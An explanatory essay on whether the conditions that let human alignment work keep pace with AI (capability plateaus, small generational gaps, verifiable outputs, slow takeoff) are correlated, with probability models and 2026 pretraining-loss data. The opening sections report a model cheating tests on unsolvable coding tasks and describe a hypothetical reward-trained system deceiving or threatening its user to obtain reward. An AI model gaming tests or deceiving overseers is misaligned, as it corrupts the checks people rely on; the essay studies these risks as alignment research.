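# Correlation among the conditions under which human alignment work can keep pace with AI

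## Labour-intensive alignment and the four conditions it relies on

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. The researcher Sam Bowman puts the problem informally, in a question repeated in a 2022 Princeton University lecture: if AI systems have skills that people find important or useful, how can people adapt the systems to reliably use those skills to do what people want? Reliability is the hard part. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) cites a finding that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default on coding tasks that have no solution.

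Developers keep replacing their best models with stronger ones, and an alignment method that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. Some methods would keep working without further human effort, but labour-intensive alignment needs new human research or checking for each model generation. This work can keep pace more easily if capabilities plateau, if each generation is only slightly stronger than the last, if people can check what the models produce, and if takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI) is slow. Many plans assume several of these conditions at once, so it matters whether the conditions tend to occur together, are independent, or make each other less likely.

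### Techniques that scale and techniques that need upkeep

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew the underlying distinction in *Scalable AI control*, an essay on Arbital. He defines AI control as getting AI systems to do what people want to the best of the systems' abilities. A control technique is scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as the systems become more capable. Christiano did not want researchers to settle for techniques that eventually break down or that need "continuous innovation in order to keep pace with AI capabilities".

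One of his two examples is a reward button. The user presses it whenever the system has done a task well, and the system learns by reinforcement, meaning trial and error towards a higher reward. This works as long as the user can tell good work from bad. Once the system is a world-class party planner and the user is not, training favours plans that look good to the user over plans that would make a good party. A more serious problem is that such a system pursues only the reward, and a more capable system has more ways to get it by deceiving or threatening the user. Anyone who keeps using the technique has to accept worse control or keep adding work.

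The other example is a self-driving car that imitates a human. Engineers record an expert's actions along with the car's sensor readings, train a model to predict what the expert would do, and have the car act on those predictions. People take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, even when they expect the car ahead to slow down, so the car brakes late too. Better machine learning would only make the car reproduce this delay more accurately. A rival system that learned directly from the goals (no crashes, a smooth ride, a quick arrival) could outperform it. Unlike in the button example, where people lose control of the system, here they keep control, but the system falls behind its rivals.

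Almost no technique carries over to a very different system without extra work, so Christiano needed a standard for how much is tolerable. He would be pleased with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or that took a constant amount of work to apply to each new problem. A technique becomes a problem when it depends on insights nobody has had yet, on an unknown and perhaps large amount of extra work, or on work that is large relative to all AI research. These burdens matter because developers compete. In slides that share the essay's title, Christiano (2017) asked for an aligned version of each AI system that is nearly as efficient as the ordinary version and stays so as the ingredients improve. Without one, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment.

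Whether a technique scales depends on the kind of progress, such as faster computers or better optimisation. The same technique may need no upkeep under one kind and a great deal under another. Christiano guessed that doing nothing special would be enough for the progress that actually occurs, and he studied less favourable paths to find useful research problems.

In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt contrasts "once-and-done" problems with ongoing ones. Error-correcting codes permanently solved the problem of noisy signals, with a small ongoing overhead, whereas every advance in computing infrastructure gives attackers new openings and security staff new work. Real problems often mix the two types. In computer security, for example, particular vulnerabilities often have clean fixes. Alignment could also be mixed, with a few problems solved permanently and the rest returning with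 each model.

### The pace requirement

For that remainder, the question is whether people can finish the work in time. Let *L* be the alignment requirement, the amount of research labour needed to make the next generation safe, in researcher-years. Let *R* be the number of researchers, *p* their productivity (1 for an average researcher today) and *T* the interval between generations in years. Labour-intensive alignment keeps pace only if

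$$L \le R \times p \times T.$$

With 100 researchers of average productivity and half a year between generations, the right-hand side is 50 researcher-years. Halving the interval reduces this to 25, with the same number of researchers and the same productivity. AI systems may also supply part of the labour, which would raise the right-hand side.

The true number of researchers is larger, but not by orders of magnitude. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in his 2022 estimate. Half a year of their work is 300 researcher-years, which is a generous upper bound because many of them do not work on the next frontier model. Halving the interval between model generations once would cancel the gain in researcher-years per generation from three years of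 growth.

The requirement *L* is harder to estimate. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives some early figures in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Turning OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into one that follows instructions took about nine months, from collecting human demonstrations to the final evaluations. Later the company could produce a fairly good model in three months, because it reused data and code. Leike thinks it would be a mistake to extrapolate from this drop, because at some point the same techniques will not align more capable models and people will need new ones, such as AI-assisted evaluation of tasks that humans struggle to judge. So *L* can fall for several generations and then rise sharply.

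People and time are also less interchangeable than multiplying them implies. Cotton-Barratt points out that some safety work may be possible only after capabilities reach a certain level, and that some may take a while to think through. Six hundred researchers working for one month would put in the same 50 researcher-years as 100 researchers working for six months, but would probably get less done.

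Shortfalls also accumulate. Suppose each generation requires 40 researcher-years of work. When generations are half a year apart, the 100 researchers can supply 50 researcher-years, 10 more than they need. When generations are a quarter of a year apart, they can supply only 25, so they fall 15 short each time and are 60 behind after four generations, or one year. How much that matters depends on how far ahead or behind they were at the start. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a widening gap between AI capability and human control can stay within an acceptable margin for some time, while a constant gap may already be too large. Earlier work can provide some of the margin. In the model of AI development in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger at every later level of capability.

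### What each condition eases

A capability plateau is a period in which the abilities of the best models rise very little or not at all. It eases *T* because the next substantially stronger model arrives later, which gives researchers more time to work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the nearest position in the forecasting literature, a "persistent bottleneck" view on which fundamental constraints limit the pace of improvement however much AI contributes to research. This is a weaker claim, because the pace can be limited without coming close to a halt. A plateau in only one input is weaker still. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, could stop yielding gains while later stages of training kept improving the model, and alignment researchers would then have no more time than before.

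The generational gap is the difference in capability between one frontier model and its successor. Small gaps ease *L*, since a successor that closely resembles its predecessor should bring fewer new problems. Bowkis and colleagues describe plans that use each generation of AI agents to help align the next, in the hope that the current generation can do the extra research if the gap stays small at every stage.

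How much small capability gaps between generations help depends on how the labour required grows with the gap. Suppose each generation takes a fixed amount *F* plus *k* for each unit of capability gained. Covering a total gain *G* in *n* generations then takes *nF + kG* researcher-years, so smaller steps increase the total. Leike's account of GPT-3 supports including a fixed amount. He judged that most of the effort of making it follow instructions did not depend on the model's size, and that a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken a similar effort. Small gaps save labour overall only if big jumps are disproportionately hard, and there is a decent argument that they are. *Continuity Assumptions* describes a hypothetical model that has some deceptive tendencies but is bad at deceiving. Researchers could test their ideas on it before they faced a competent deceiver, but a large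 jump would skip that stage. The essay adds that continuity, meaning progress without sudden jumps, does not solve alignment by itself.

An output is verifiable if people can reliably check its correctness or safety with much less effort than it takes to produce. Verifiability helps with *p*, because a researcher who can check work quickly gets through more of it in a year. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many of these, including deciding what a set of test results implies about a model's safety. On such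 tasks, a worse problem than low productivity is that researchers may approve a lot of mistaken work and believe they have met the pace requirement, as in the party planner example.

Slow takeoff here means that the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI takes years, not weeks or months. Like a plateau, it eases *T*, but capabilities keep rising throughout. Usage varies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "slow" for decades or centuries and called months to years "moderate". According to AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, Christiano defined slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. One hundred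 researchers would then have 150 researcher-years for the whole passage. They would have 600 if it took six years and fewer than 12 if it took six weeks.

Slow takeoff and small gaps are easy to confuse, partly because people have often said "slow" when they meant "smooth". The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to this usage because smooth progress may well be faster in calendar time, since AI then contributes to AI development throughout, not only near the end. *Agreements Have a Clock* separates time from gap size by counting two dangers, one from having a model in use, which grows with every month, and one from training a stronger model with unknown properties, which grows with every unit of capability gained.

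Each condition is supported by a separate argument, and someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. People argue for a plateau by pointing to limits on the inputs to AI progress, and for small gaps by pointing to the steadiness of past progress. The argument for verifiable outputs depends on the nature of the tasks, and the argument for slow takeoff depends on how much advances in AI research can speed up further research.

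The conditions can also partly substitute for one another, because they act on terms of the same inequality. If the next generation requires 100 researcher-years and the available people can supply 50, doubling the interval, halving the requirement or doubling productivity would each close the shortfall. But if nobody can judge whether a piece of safety research is right, productivity on that task is close to zero, and a longer interval adds very little.

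### Two senses of correlation

The question of whether the conditions are correlated has two meanings, one of which concerns causes in the world. Two events are positively correlated when the probability that both occur exceeds the product of their separate probabilities. According to the common cause principle, which *Distinguishing Causality Principles* (2012) examines, such a correlation arises either from a direct causal link between the events or, if they are causally independent, from a common cause. For instance, a shortage of computing hardware could both hold capabilities flat now and slow a later takeoff. Causes can also make one condition tend to fail when another holds.

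The other sense concerns a forecaster's beliefs. Cosma Shalizi gives a simple case in *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012). Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 75% of the time, the other 25%. An observer who does not know which coin was picked should give the first toss a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the observer should raise the chance of heads on the next toss to 62.5%, because the coin is now more likely to be the 75% one. The first toss changes the observer's estimate without affecting the second toss itself.

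When two estimates in AI forecasting depend on the same doubtful assumption, their errors are correlated. In nuclear risk assessment, EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, calls this "state-of-knowledge correlation", and the guidance document NUREG-1855 calls it epistemic correlation. A forecaster might, for example, estimate both the likelihood of a plateau and the reliability of human checking from the same benchmark scores. If the benchmarks measure ability badly, both estimates go wrong, even if neither condition affects the other. Bowkis and colleagues warn of the same problem in safety assessments, where pieces of evidence share assumptions and methods. An assessor who misjudges the overlap can reach a badly wrong conclusion from individually sound results.

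Both kinds of correlation change the odds that all four conditions hold at once, but only causal links let people improve one condition by changing another. If a longer interval between generations makes outputs easier to check, a developer who delays a release improves both conditions. If the two are correlated only in a forecaster's beliefs, the delay lengthens the interval without making outputs easier to check, just as turning a coin heads up by hand doesn't change its bias.

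## How correlation changes the odds that all four conditions hold

Separate estimates of the chances of a plateau, small generational gaps, verifiable outputs and slow takeoff give only a range for the chance that all four hold. Where the chance falls in that range depends on how the conditions are correlated.

### The range that separate probabilities allow

Let $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ be the probabilities of the four conditions. The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, are

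$$\max(0,\ p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4-3)\ \le\ P(\text{all four hold})\ \le\ \min(p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4).$$

The probability that all four conditions hold can be no higher than the probability of the least likely one. If each condition has a 0.9 chance of holding, each has a 0.1 chance of failing. In the worst case the failures never overlap, so the chance that at least one condition fails is 0.4 and the chance that all four hold is 0.6. If each condition has only a 0.7 chance of holding, the failure probabilities add up to 1.2, so at least one condition could fail in every possible outcome, and the lower bound is zero. The lower bound is above zero only when the four probabilities average more than 0.75.

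| Probability of each condition | Lowest chance of all four | Chance if independent | Highest chance of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.656 | 0.9 |

Assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of the range in every row, so a forecaster who multiplies the four numbers gets close to the most pessimistic answer consistent with them. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) encourages risk analysts with little evidence to use tools besides single probabilities. The Fréchet range is one such tool, since it requires no guess about how the conditions are correlated. But when each condition has a probability of 0.5 or 0.7, the range is too wide to be much use to a planner.

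### One shared factor

A narrower answer needs an assumption about how the conditions move together. The one-factor normal model makes that assumption with a single number. Credit analysts use it for borrowers who may default together, and Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, sets it out for that purpose. Applied to the four conditions, it gives each condition *i* a hidden score

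$$X_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,V+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i .$$

Here *V* is a factor that all four conditions share, such as a shortage of computing hardware, and $\varepsilon_i$ represents the influences specific to condition *i*. *V* and the four $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two scores. Condition *i* holds when $X_i$ exceeds a threshold *t*, which is set to give the condition its chosen probability and is 0 for a probability of 0.5.

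Once *V* has a definite value, nothing else connects the conditions, and each holds with probability

$$q(V)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\rho}\,V-t}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below *x*. The chance that all four hold is the average of $q(V)^4$ over the possible values of *V*.

When each condition has a probability of 0.5 and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that all four hold can be found without integration. The score is then $(V+\varepsilon_i)/\sqrt{2}$, so condition *i* holds exactly when $\varepsilon_i$ is greater than $-V$. Since the bell curve is symmetric, $-V$ is also a standard normal draw. All four conditions hold when $-V$ is the smallest of five independent draws from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/5, or 0.2. For *n* conditions it is $1/(n+1)$. The general formula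 in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) gives the same result, because at this correlation it reduces to the integral of $x^n$ from 0 to 1.

Under the same rule, the first condition holds with probability 1/2, the first two with probability 1/3, the first three with probability 1/4 and all four with probability 1/5. Dividing each figure by the one before it gives the chance that the next condition holds once the earlier ones do, which is 2/3 for the second, 3/4 for the third and 4/5 for the fourth. If the conditions were independent, each chance would stay at 1/2. The chances rise because each success is evidence that *V* is high. The arithmetic is the same whether *V* is a real cause or only something the forecaster does not know, like the bias of a coin picked at random from two.

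With every condition at 0.5, the model gives these figures:

| Correlation between scores | All four hold | Fourth holds, once three do | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.9375 |
| 0.25 | 0.126 | 0.68 | 0.874 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.291 | 0.89 | 0.709 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Correlation raises the chance that all four conditions hold by a larger proportion when each condition is less likely to hold. If each has a 0.5 chance, a correlation of 0.5 more than triples the joint chance. The same correlation raises the joint chance from 0.24 to about 0.41 if each has a 0.7 chance, and only from 0.656 to about 0.74 if each has a 0.9 chance.

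The parameter $\rho$ is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes. Palaisti gives the conversion. When $\rho$ is 0.5 and each condition has probability 0.5, two conditions both hold with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 under independence, and the correlation between the outcomes is also 1/3. A forecaster who took a correlation from a record of yes-or-no events and entered it as $\rho$ would understate how strongly the conditions are correlated.

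The model also assumes that the shared factor affects every condition equally and in the same direction, but neither assumption is essential. Curnow and Dunnett (1962), in *The Numerical Evaluation of Certain Multivariate Normal Integrals*, describe a version in which each variable has its own positive or negative weight on the factor. The joint probability is still a single integral that is easy to evaluate numerically.

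### Needing every condition and needing any one

The last column of the table moves in the opposite direction from the others. Palaisti proves that a higher correlation always raises both the chance that all of a set of events happen and the chance that none do. As correlation increases, the chance of success rises from 0.0625 to 0.2 to 0.5 for a plan that needs all four conditions, but falls from 0.9375 to 0.8 to 0.5 for a plan that needs any one of them. At perfect correlation, the four conditions amount to a single condition, so both plans have the same chance.

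Reliability engineers call these arrangements series and parallel systems. A series system, such as a chain, works only if every component works, while a parallel system, such as a set of backup generators, works as long as one component does. If failures tend to coincide, an engineer who assumes they are independent will underestimate the reliability of a series system and overestimate that of a parallel one.

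This result does not depend on bell curves. In a 1966 note for Boeing's research laboratories, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, defined a set of random variables as associated if

$$\operatorname{Cov}[F(T),\,G(T)]\ \ge\ 0$$

for every pair of non-decreasing functions *F* and *G*. Here *T* stands for the whole set of variables, Cov is the covariance (positive when two quantities tend to be high together), and a function is non-decreasing if raising any one variable never lowers it. For associated yes-or-no variables they proved two inequalities. The chance that all of them hold is at least the product of their separate chances of holding, and the chance that all of them fail is at least the product of their separate chances of failing.

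To prove the first inequality, we represent each condition by a variable that is 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails. Let *F* be the first variable and *G* the product of the other three. Both are non-decreasing functions of associated variables, so their covariance is at least zero, and the chance that all four conditions hold is at least $p_1$ times the chance that the other three do. Repeating this step for the remaining conditions gives a lower bound of $p_1p_2p_3p_4$. The second inequality follows because associated variables stay associated when 0 and 1 are swapped in all of them.

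To use the theorem, a planner must be able to tell whether the conditions are associated. Esary and colleagues showed that independent variables are associated, and so are any non-decreasing functions of them. A planner can therefore establish association by tracing the four conditions to independent background causes, provided that no cause favours one condition while harming another. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) extends the theory to variables with infinitely many values.

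Evidence that each pair of conditions is independent, or even mildly positively correlated, does not by itself settle the chance that all four hold. For example, if you toss two fair coins, any two of these events are independent: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the coins land differently. Yet all three can never happen together. The argument therefore also has to account for the causes that the conditions share.

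Few plans need all four conditions or only one. In the one-factor model, if the correlation is 0.5 and each condition has probability 0.5, the number of conditions that hold is equally likely to be anything from zero to four, with probability 0.2 each. A plan that needs at least three conditions succeeds with probability 0.4, compared with 0.3125 under independence. A plan that needs at least two succeeds with probability 0.6, compared with 0.6875. So correlation helps plans that need three or four of the conditions and hurts plans that need only one or two.

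For more irregular plans, Esary and colleagues derived a lower bound from minimal cuts, the smallest sets of components whose joint failure stops the system. If the components are associated, the system's chance of working is at least the product of each cut's chance of containing a working component. Suppose a plan needs verifiable outputs and also needs time, which either a plateau or slow takeoff would provide. Its two cuts are verifiable outputs alone, and the plateau together with slow takeoff. If each condition has probability 0.5 and the correlation is 0.5, the bound is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The true probability in the one-factor model is 5/12, about 0.42.

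### Why four conditions cannot all oppose one another

Two conditions can be perfect opposites, with a correlation of −1, but three conditions cannot all be perfect opposites of each other. For example, if gaps are small exactly when there is no plateau, and also exactly when outputs are not verifiable, then plateaus and verifiable outputs always occur together.

The general limit follows from the fact that a variance cannot be negative. Rescale each of four variables to have variance 1 and let *r* be the average of the six correlations between pairs. The variance of their sum is then

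$$4+12r\ \ge\ 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\ge-\tfrac13 .$$

The lowest possible average correlation between pairs of *n* variables is $-1/(n-1)$, which gets closer to zero as *n* grows. For four conditions it is −1/3, a value that also appears in the geometry of a regular tetrahedron. Pinasco and colleagues calculate that lines from the tetrahedron's centre to any two of its corners meet at an angle whose cosine is −1/3, and four arrows cannot all point further apart than that. Some pairs of conditions can be more negatively correlated, but other pairs must compensate. If two of the six correlations are −1, the remaining four must average at least zero.

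Even with a floor of −1/3, negative correlation can stop all four conditions from ever holding together. Suppose that exactly two of the four always hold and that every pair is equally likely to be the one that does. Each condition then has probability 0.5 and each pair has correlation −1/3. A plan that needs all four never succeeds, while a plan that needs at least one always does. Joag-Dev and Proschan, in *Negative Association of Random Variables*, study negative association, a property that negatively correlated normal variables have. It implies that the chance of all the conditions holding is at most the product of their separate chances, so assuming independence is too optimistic for a plan that needs them all.

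### The multiple stage fallacy

Most people would estimate the odds that four uncertain conditions all hold by multiplying four 0.5s together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a broader version of this habit the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and ends up with a tiny number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* takes its main example from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

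The one-factor model fits this case surprisingly well. With six stages at 0.5 each and a correlation of 0.5, the chance of passing all six is 1/7, or 14%. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 5/7, or 71%. The match with the market price is partly luck, since nobody measured the correlation and Yudkowsky chose the example because the forecast had failed. The calculation still shows how far a few successes should move a forecaster who started at 50% for every stage.

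Arbital lists several mistakes that can combine. People multiply the probability each stage had at the outset instead of its probability given that every earlier stage succeeded. Even those who know this adjust too little, because imagining a success changes their view of the world less than a real one would. They overlook routes that skip a stage. They also avoid probabilities near 1, so a longer list produces a smaller answer. The online dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of a claim with a true probability of 0.9 that is split into 24 parts. If each part is given 0.95, the product is 0.29. Someone who treated the parts as independent would have to give each about 0.996 to recover 0.9.

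Arguments that need only one success have the opposite weakness. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* notes that slightly overestimating many separate routes adds up to a large overestimate of the whole. Correlation makes this worse, because routes that fail together provide less backup than their number suggests. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a method from Cappelen and colleagues, who treat human survival of advanced AI as resting on four layers: a technical plateau, a cultural plateau in which society halts development, alignment, and oversight. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each layer had a 0.5 chance of failing, the risk would be 0.0625 if the failures were independent and 0.2 if they had a correlation of 0.5. Cappelen and colleagues estimate each layer's chance of failing on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. This is correct, but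 the estimator must then imagine a world where several defences have already failed. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) objects that the method may overstate the danger by missing other ways to survive, such as a world with many competing superhuman systems.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should estimate probabilities in stages goes too far. He had criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that he used conditional probabilities throughout. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He admits that it is hard to take imagined successes fully into account, but points out that businesses routinely estimate stage by stage how many people will complete a purchase,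 and do much better than by guessing the total. Such businesses can count how many people go on from one step to the next, though, which no forecaster can do for the conditions of a single future takeoff.

An answer to *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* makes the logical point. The rule

$$P(A,B,C,D)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B)\,P(D\mid A,B,C)$$

is true, where the bar means "given that". The fault lies in poor conditional estimates or in stages that the outcome does not really require. The same answer gives a reason why the estimates need not rise. If a development team has noticed and fixed three problems only after they occurred, its record makes it less likely that the team will prevent a fourth in advance. Three successes at repair are then bad news about prevention.

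Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and reached 0.4%. They concede that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". In a world on course for transformative AGI, they expected chip factories and power plants to be built faster, which raised their estimate for that step, but they also expected more regulation and a higher risk of war, which lowered their estimates for others. Whether they adjusted enough is open to dispute, but assuming positive correlation throughout would have hidden the steps that become less likely when earlier ones succeed.

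Joseph Carlsmith faced the same difficulty in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which uses a chain of premises to estimate the danger. He accepts that he may have understated the correlation among the premises. But he argues that stating an argument in fewer premises can hide how many things it requires, and that some outcomes do require many things to be true. As a partial check, he restated his argument with fewer premises and also framed it in terms of things going well.

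For labour-intensive alignment, applying the chain rule means asking at each step how likely the next condition is if the earlier ones hold. For example, if capabilities have plateaued, successive models differ little and people can check what they produce, is slow takeoff more likely than it seemed at the outset, and why? Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 requires a cause that favours all four conditions, or evidence about one of them. A cause that brings on a plateau but makes outputs harder to check could push the later probabilities below 0.5.

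## Plateaus, generational gaps and the speed of takeoff

A capability plateau, small generational gaps and slow takeoff all concern the pace of progress, but they are separate conditions, connected only loosely by simple arithmetic. Takeoff can be fast even when generational gaps are small, and a plateau can end in a large gap.

### Gap size and cadence

On any scale of capability,

$$\text{progress per year}=\text{average generational gap}\times\text{generations per year}.$$

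Suppose a developer's models improve by 12 index points a year. The developer could release two models a year, each 6 points better than the last, or six models, each 2 points better. Either way, its best model gains 60 points in five years. Slow takeoff requires the yearly improvement to stay low, and small gaps between models don't ensure this because more frequent releases can make up for them.

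Anthropic's models give a sense of how large real gaps are. Anthropic keeps an internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that unreleased models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public ones of the same date, based on a graph of the internal scores from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trend was 29 points a year, so each gap amounted to about three weeks of progress. A company that produced a successor this close to its predecessor every three weeks would still gain 29 points a year.

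The gap also depends on which models one counts. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone can look like steady progress with one jump at Mythos, its largest class of model, but that interpretation no longer holds when unreleased models are included. Researchers inside the company can study the intermediate models, while outsiders see the whole increase at once.

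At a fixed speed, smaller gaps leave less time for each generation. If capability rises by *v* points a year and each generation gains *g* points, a new generation arrives every *g*/*v* years, and the pace requirement becomes

$$L(g)\le R\times p\times \frac{g}{v}.$$

In a hypothetical example, there are 100 researchers of average productivity, progress is 12 points a year, and a jump of $g$ points requires $10+g^2$ researcher-years. This invented formula has a fixed part, 10, and a squared term that makes big jumps disproportionately hard.

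| Gap in points | Interval | Researcher-years available | Researcher-years required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 8.3 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 months | 16.7 | 14 |
| 6 | 6 months | 50 | 46 |
| 8 | 8 months | 66.7 | 74 |

Gaps between about 1.5 and 6.9 points work. Below that range, the fixed work for each generation recurs too often, and above it, each jump is too hard. If progress exceeds about 15.8 points a year, no gap size works. The exact figures depend on the formula, but any requirement of this form has some speed beyond which a developer can't solve the problem by taking smaller steps.

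### Flat pretraining and rising scores

During a true capability plateau, the gaps between model generations are small by the same identity, as long as new models keep appearing. But people often announce a plateau when only one input has flattened, which in recent years has been pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published enough to test whether gaps stayed small while pretraining was flat.

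In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, released the company's pretraining losses for models going back to GPT-3.5, partly as a possible basis for shared limits on development. The losses are log-perplexities on a fixed set of the company's own code. Log-perplexity is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. Nearly three years later, GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4's level. Losses fell below 0.8 in 2026, and the model that began to solve open mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76, or 2.1 equally likely tokens.

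In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. On their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Capabilities did not stand still during the flat stretch. In Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

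| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the same numbers, which fit OpenAI's own figure of about 0.91 for GPT-4. The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 with no change in loss, then by another 6.5 from o1 to o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, also with nearly equal losses. So the gap between successive models ranged from 3 to 15.5 points while pretraining loss stayed nearly flat. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and which, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not measure.

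In 2026 the two measures diverged in the other direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, covers a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss fell suddenly while neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ not only in loss but also in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and that how much each contributes to the strength of OpenAI's models has varied over time.

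The index shows no break of any size, which is odd given a rough calculation. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. If that rate held generally, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year from pretraining alone. One pair of models is weak evidence for a rate, but without a break in the index, the loss curve is not a sound basis for inferring generational gaps.

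Pachocki also urges caution because some of the data is inherently unpredictable. The loss therefore has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, small falls in loss would go with large gains in ability. If the floor were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss, and a further fall of only 0.08 would remove half of the rest. A loss curve that seemed to be levelling off could therefore hide growing gaps in ability.

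The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned whether the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. The test set is small, which could distort the curve. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. Newer models might also have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's own.

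However, Microsoft reports a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same data, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so low losses are not unique to OpenAI's training runs. Techkoll adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly and on different data. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is much less certain, since METR's estimates range from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the early or late part of the curve.

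### What accumulates during a stall

Even a true plateau can end in a large gap, because inputs such as chips, data or research ideas can pile up unused until a developer finds a way to apply them together. This buildup is usually called an "overhang". Progress can then be sudden even if it increases smoothly with the inputs.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's 2026 losses this way. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the stored research, and then used its accumulated computing power in a few successive scale-ups. gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat and does not claim to know that it is true. Pachocki's own explanation is close to it,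 since he attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and only in a smaller part to automation. Spread evenly from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have been about 0.04 a year. OpenAI got most of it in a few months.

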